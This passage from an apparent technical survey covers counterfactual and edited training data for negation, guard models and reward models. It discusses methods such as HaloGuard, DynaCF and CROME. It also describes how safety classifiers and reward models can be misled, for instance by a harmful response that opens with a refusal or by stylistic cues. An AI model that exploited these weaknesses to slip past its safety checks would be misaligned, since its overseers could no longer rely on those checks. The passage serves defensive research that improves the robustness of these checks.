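|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Negation | 72.9% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| Replaced words | 64.3% | 77.4% | 80.8% |

Training on negation edits helped with negation and slightly hurt performance on the other two types of edit. Training on replaced words hardly helped with negation. On the inference dataset SNLI, training on pairs made by inserting words lowered accuracy on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%.

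Joshi and He also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which several features determine the label but editors change only some of them. The unedited features then look irrelevant, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. For one case, they calculated that the edited data do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

The edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In SNLI, negation was already a sign of contradiction, and the crowd workers who edited the sentences also used negation to create contradictions. Models trained on the edited data were less accurate on sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions (55.7%, down from 63.3%). To avoid this, editors would have to add "not" about equally often whichever label they are editing towards.

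Edited data also helped stronger models less. On MultiNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### Training on negation itself

Rezaei and Blanco built that balance into their own method, which gives a pretrained model extra training on two tasks using Wikipedia. In the first, the model predicts whether the next sentence will contain a negation (Tan and Blanco later used this task for affixal negation). In the second, it sees two sentences and decides whether the second follows the first. The wrong continuations are the real ones with their polarity reversed. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" is right and "It displayed some images" is wrong. Half the reversals add a negation and half remove one, so the model can't tell which continuation is right just by checking for a negation.

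The extra training improved accuracy on CondaQA by between 1.8 and 9.1 points, depending on the model and task. The second task raised the larger BERT model's accuracy from 48.5% to 51.9%, and the share of questions it got right for all four versions of a passage from 3.6% to 11.1%. The first task raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 45.4% to 47.2%, which on its own would look like progress on negation, but the share it got right for all four versions fell from 3.4% to 2.7%.

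*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used a language model to write examples of many kinds of negation and hedging, then used the examples to train models that represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Scores on negation tests rose sharply while general performance held up. The same examples also improved a large language model's handling of negation but slightly reduced its performance in mathematics.

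Neither paper trained a safety classifier or a reward model. A safety classifier built on a model with this training might initially handle "not" better, but fine-tuning could still teach it to treat refusal wording as evidence that a response is safe.

### Matched prompts for a guard model

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on matched prompts. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. A request for help with arson might have a counterpart about how investigators identify arson. The developers cite Kaushik and Gardner as models but say their own pairs are not strict minimal edits, because the harmless prompts have to resemble what real users ask.

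They kept both prompts in a pair, and all their translations, in the same data split so that the guard would not train on one prompt and be tested on a nearly identical one.

The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven tests of prompt classification, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards. HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed many of these errors and attributed most of the misses to wrong labels in the tests, but they judged the labels by the same policy they had used to train the guard.

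These results can't show how much the pairs contributed, because the developers don't report results for a version trained without them. The training data also drew on the training portions of several of the test datasets, which may have raised the scores. XSTest, the obvious test for reliance on alarming words, was one of the sources of training prompts, so it can't serve as an independent check. HaloGuard checks only prompts, so it can't detect a harmful response that begins with a refusal.

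Edits can easily create a new cue. For an early version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so it learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Translating both sides of each pair only partly solved the problem. In multilingual tests, the smaller version still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English.

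### DynaCF: giving less weight to fragile comparisons

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses edited responses to set how much a reward model learns from each human comparison. Simple rules produce versions of the chosen response with less formatting, less repetition or a plainer tone. If these edits greatly change the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the reward model is probably relying on style.

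Let $m$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m_k$ the same gap after edit $k$. With $K$ edited versions, the sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{\text{number of edits with } m_k < 0}{K}$$

The first part is the average change in the gap. The second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for edits that put the rejected response ahead. The comparison's usual Bradley–Terry loss is then multiplied by the weight

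$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Here are two invented comparisons, with $\mu = 0.5$:

| | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gap without bullet points | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gap with a plainer tone | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average change | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Penalty for reversals | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity $s$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weight $w$ | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Comparison B has less influence because the model's preference depends on tone. The weights change during training as the reward model changes. Calculating them once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training.

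| Test | 4B model, ordinary | 4B model, DynaCF | 8B model, ordinary | 8B model, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 80.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| RewardBench 2, all | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The smaller model gained more, but it only matched random guessing on the hard comparisons. The method adds about 12% to the cost of training.

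DynaCF uses only edits that should preserve meaning, so it can make a reward model less dependent on style but doesn't directly teach it how "not" changes meaning. Its safeguards could also miss an edit that accidentally removes a negation. For ordinary conversations, an edited response must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, and a version that had lost its only "not" would easily meet that threshold. The training would then treat the reward model's correct reaction to the changed meaning as a fault.

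### CROME: making answers better or worse

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces CROME, a method that trains reward models on edits of both kinds. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

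To discourage reliance on style, CROME also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a pair labeled a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. Developers don't have to know which features of style mislead the model, and they don't need paraphrases, which might accidentally change the meaning. But the tie label is doubtful for safety, because dangerous instructions are still worse than a harmless answer even when neither fits the question.

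The table shows RewardBench results for a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Section | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Harder chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |

CROME improved most on safety but did worse than RRM on both chat sections. In a pairwise version built on the same model, CROME beat the other two methods on 21 of 23 alterations from a reconstruction of reWordBench. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many responses, CROME's picks complied with fewer harmful requests, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones.

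Some of the edits that make an answer inaccurate may simply add "not", but the researchers don't report how many do or test negated answers separately.

### Finding cues that nobody listed

Developers can write pairs for refusals or hedges only if they suspect that those cues matter. Two methods search for a reward model's weaknesses instead. In one, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes features that might explain why one response outscored another. The researchers test each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If a feature raises scores without improving the answer, they add it to rejected responses and train the reward model to keep preferring the chosen ones.

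In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) steer a language model towards words that the reward model scores low when writing good responses, and towards words that it scores high when writing bad ones. They turn the reward model's resulting errors into new training comparisons. Reward models trained on these comparisons were generally more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelling, but the researchers didn't test negation or refusals.

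| Method | Extra training | Source of the edited examples | Must developers know the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reviews | yes | crowd workers | no, but editors must change the right features |
| Polarity reversal on Wikipedia | yes | grammar rules | yes |
| HaloGuard | yes | a language model and a detailed safety policy | partly |
| DynaCF | yes | rules for changing style | yes |
| CROME | yes | a language model | no |
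| RewardExplainer | yes | a language model that also finds the cues | no |
| Pathmanathan and Huang's method | yes | the reward model's own errors | no |

Developers can switch off a guard's faulty components or remove a reward model's hedging direction without changing the rest of the model, but they need examples of the cue to find those components or that direction. To use the paraphrase regulariser, they need paraphrases and must retrain the model, but they don't need a list of cues.

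### Avoiding overcorrection

Training pairs can replace one spurious correlation with its opposite. If developers added apologies only to rejected responses, a reward model could learn to penalize apologies and give genuine refusals lower scores. Adding the same apologies to chosen responses about as often would prevent this.

In WildGuardMix, every refusal of a harmful prompt has the label "harmless". To make the data more balanced, its developers could copy the 8,341 harmful responses, put a refusal in front of each copy and keep the label "harmful". A guard that treated every response with a refusal as harmless and every other response as harmful would then be right on 64% of the responses to harmful prompts, down from 89%. Responses with refusals would still be harmless more often than other responses, as they should be, but the guard would have to use more than the first sentence to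 classify them accurately. Developers would need to vary the wording and position of the added refusals, or the guard might learn to recognise only those.
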